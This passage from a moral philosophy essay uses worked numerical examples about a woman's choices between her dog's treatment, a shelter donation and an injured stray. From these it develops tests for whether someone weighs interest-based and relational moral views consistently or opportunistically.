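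The experiments can't show which ground is correct, or that favouring one's own dog is like favouring a victim because of his race. In the survey by Uhlmann and colleagues, 54 per cent of students said that a victim's social distance from them was morally relevant. They may be wrong, but someone who openly gives weight to a relationship isn't breaking her own principle.

### Different deciding grounds, same weights

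A person can cite relationships in one case and interests in the next without switching between grounds. Suppose the woman can't divide her money and has to choose between the full treatment and the shelter. With credences of 0.6 in the interest-based view and 0.4 in the relational view, the treatment scores 6.6 and the shelter 5.2. The interest-based view favours the shelter, so the treatment scores higher only because of the relational view, and she might explain her choice by saying that she couldn't abandon an old companion.

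On the way home she finds a stray that a car has hit. She can take it to the vet or get back in time for her own dog's evening walk, which it loves. Helping the stray scores 10 on the interest-based view and 3 on the relational view, while the walk scores 1 and 5. The combined scores are 7.2 for helping the stray and 2.6 for the walk, and this time she would cite the animal's pain to explain her choice.

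| Choice | Effect of the interest-based view | Effect of the relational view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment instead of shelter | 0.6 × (5 − 8) = −1.8 | 0.4 × (9 − 1) = 3.2 | Treatment, by 1.4 |
| Stray instead of walk | 0.6 × (10 − 1) = 5.4 | 0.4 × (3 − 5) = −0.8 | Stray, by 4.6 |

Her weights stayed the same in both cases, and the other ground counted against her choice each time, but the amount at stake on each view changed. Someone who heard only her explanations might miss this and accuse her of using whichever ground she liked. Similarly, Danaher can be open to friendship with machines and oppose creating machines with moral standing, because the risks differ.

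Both of her choices make sense if her credence in the interest-based view is between 2/11 and 8/11, or about 0.18 and 0.73. Now suppose she had chosen the shelter over the treatment and the walk over the stray. The first choice requires a credence above 0.73 and the second a credence below 0.18, so no single credence can justify both. If the shelter puts donors' names on a plaque and she doesn't want blood on her car seats, she probably chose what suited her in each case and then picked the ground that justified it.

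This check assumes that she averages and gives honest scores. Someone who bargains between her theories might instead let each one settle the decision that is most important by its standards, and so act entirely on interests one day and on relationships the next. That isn't opportunistic if imaginary negotiators representing the theories could have agreed to it without knowing which result she would find convenient.

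### Paying to change back

Changing weights can also leave a person worse off by every standard she accepts. Suppose the woman has booked the full treatment, and each change of plan carries a fee worth half a point on each view. On Monday she thinks only about interests and pays the fee to send the money to the shelter. On Tuesday she thinks only about her years with the dog and pays it again to change back to the treatment.

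| Stage | Interest-based view | Relational view |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment booked | 5 | 9 |
| Monday: shelter, after one fee | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Tuesday: treatment, after two fees | 4 | 8 |

Each change looks like an improvement by the view she has in mind that day, but she ends with the treatment she started with and is a point worse off by each view. This is a clear case of what Callicott warned about, that acting on contradictory principles could lead to actions that are "either incoherent or mutually canceling". If she had kept her credences at 0.6 and 0.4, she would have stayed with the treatment, because moving to the shelter would have reduced her average from 6.6 to 4.7. With a fixed credence of 0.9 in the interest-based view, she would have paid one fee to move to the shelter and stayed there.

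A person can pay twice without being inconsistent. The vet might say on Monday that the dog is dying and that treatment would do little good, then discover on Tuesday that the test results belonged to another animal. The woman would have good reason to pay to change her plans both times. The same is true if she is sincerely persuaded by a strong argument on Monday and by a decisive reply to it on Tuesday.

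More importantly, a true opportunist may never lose money this way. The passer-by who cites nature to avoid getting wet, and animal welfare to stop his neighbours hunting, gets what he wants each time and has no reason to pay to change back. Detecting him requires different tests, because the fees only expose people who waver.

### Tests for principled use

One test is whether the person fixed her weights before she knew which option they would favour. The woman could write down her credences and her reasons for them before the vet tells her what the treatment costs. Rough credences are enough, because dividing the money ranks first across a wide range of them. If she already faces the decision, she can ask what she would advise a stranger with the same credences and a similar dog.

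She should also settle her scoring in advance. Otherwise she could keep her credences fixed and still favor whatever she wants to do, either by raising its score or by changing how scores on one view convert into scores on the other. Someone who assigns theories to areas of life, as Stone does, would have to decide beforehand which area covers a case like the bison.

Fixing the weights early isn't enough, because people can often predict which weights will suit them. A man who likes cheap pork might settle on a low credence in the interest-based view years before anyone challenges him. So another test is whether he keeps the same weights when the result is unwelcome. Suppose he thinks people should rescue stray dogs from severe pain, even though he has never met the dogs, and such a rescue scores 8 on the interest-based view. With a credence of 0.6 in that view, the rescue contributes 4.8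 points. If a pig would suffer as much, sparing it also contributes 4.8 points, and he can't reduce them to zero by saying he has no relationship with pigs. He might still give dogs something extra because they belong to human society, but that doesn't cancel what he owes to pigs.

The test also applies to relational claims. If a man says a company must keep his companion chatbot running because of their bond, he should give the same weight to his neighbour's bond with hers, even when shutting hers down would make his run faster.

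The trolley experiment suggests a way to apply this test. A person should look at the welcome and unwelcome cases together, but since the first case can influence how she judges the second, she should also try starting with the unwelcome one. If her weights depend on the order, she can't rely on them yet.

People should also be able to revise their weights, since they couldn't learn if the weights were fixed. A revision is acceptable if the person can give a reason for it other than convenience and accepts its consequences in other cases. Suppose the woman reads DeGrazia and Millum on the beaten bird and raises her credence in the interest-based view from 0.6 to 0.8. The shelter now scores higher than the full treatment, 6.6 to 5.8. If she then has to choose between helping a stranger's suffering dog and spending a pleasant afternoon with her own, she has to use 0.8 there too.

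Judgments about cases can be good reasons to revise one's view. If a theory implies that killing hermits is permissible, that counts against it, and a person may lower her credence in it. But it is hard to tell a result that seems wrong from one that is merely unwelcome. Imagining someone else bearing the burden helps. If the woman finds it outrageous for morality to require a large gift to the shelter only when the money is hers, her reaction is poor evidence against the interest-based view.

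### Adjusting the credences

An opportunist who understands these tests could keep to the formula but change the credences. The woman only has to raise her credence in the interest-based view from 0.6 to 0.75 to justify sending everything to the shelter instead of paying for the full treatment. Nobody else can check her credence, and she may not know it precisely herself.

She can't choose her credence, any more than she can choose to believe that it will rain, but she can influence it by choosing what to read and when to stop. Piazza and Loughnan mention an unpublished study of 120 people in which those more committed to eating meat were less interested in reading about the intelligence of pigs (a correlation of −0.28). For dogs, the correlation was almost zero (−0.01). This is one small study, and it concerned facts about animals, but people could avoid moral arguments in the same way.

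She can check herself by asking how she expects her reading to change her credence. If her credence is 0.6 and she thinks a book has an even chance of raising it to 0.7, she should think the book is equally likely to lower it to 0.5. If she expects her reading to push her towards the convenient view on balance, either she should have changed her credence already or she is choosing her books to get that result. A book meant to persuade will probably contain persuasive arguments whether or not its conclusion is true, so she should also read the best reply before changing her credence.

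Small adjustments do limited harm. If her honest credence is 0.6, but she talks herself down to 0.49 because she can't bear to give her dog the cheaper treatment, she will pay for the full treatment instead of dividing the money. By her honest credences, she loses only 0.4 points, because the two options were close. Ignoring a whole ground can do far more harm. If she considered only relationships when she found the stray, she would leave it in the road and lose 4.6 points.

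Small adjustments in credence also can't justify every conclusion. Suppose the woman would like to keep the money, and dividing it would lower her score by 3 points on every view. Before that deduction, dividing scores 7 on both of her theories, so shifting credence from one to the other can't justify keeping it. She would need a credence above 4/7 (about 0.57) in a third view on which dogs give her no reason to help. She began with no credence in that view, and a friend who knew this could reasonably ask what had changed her mind.
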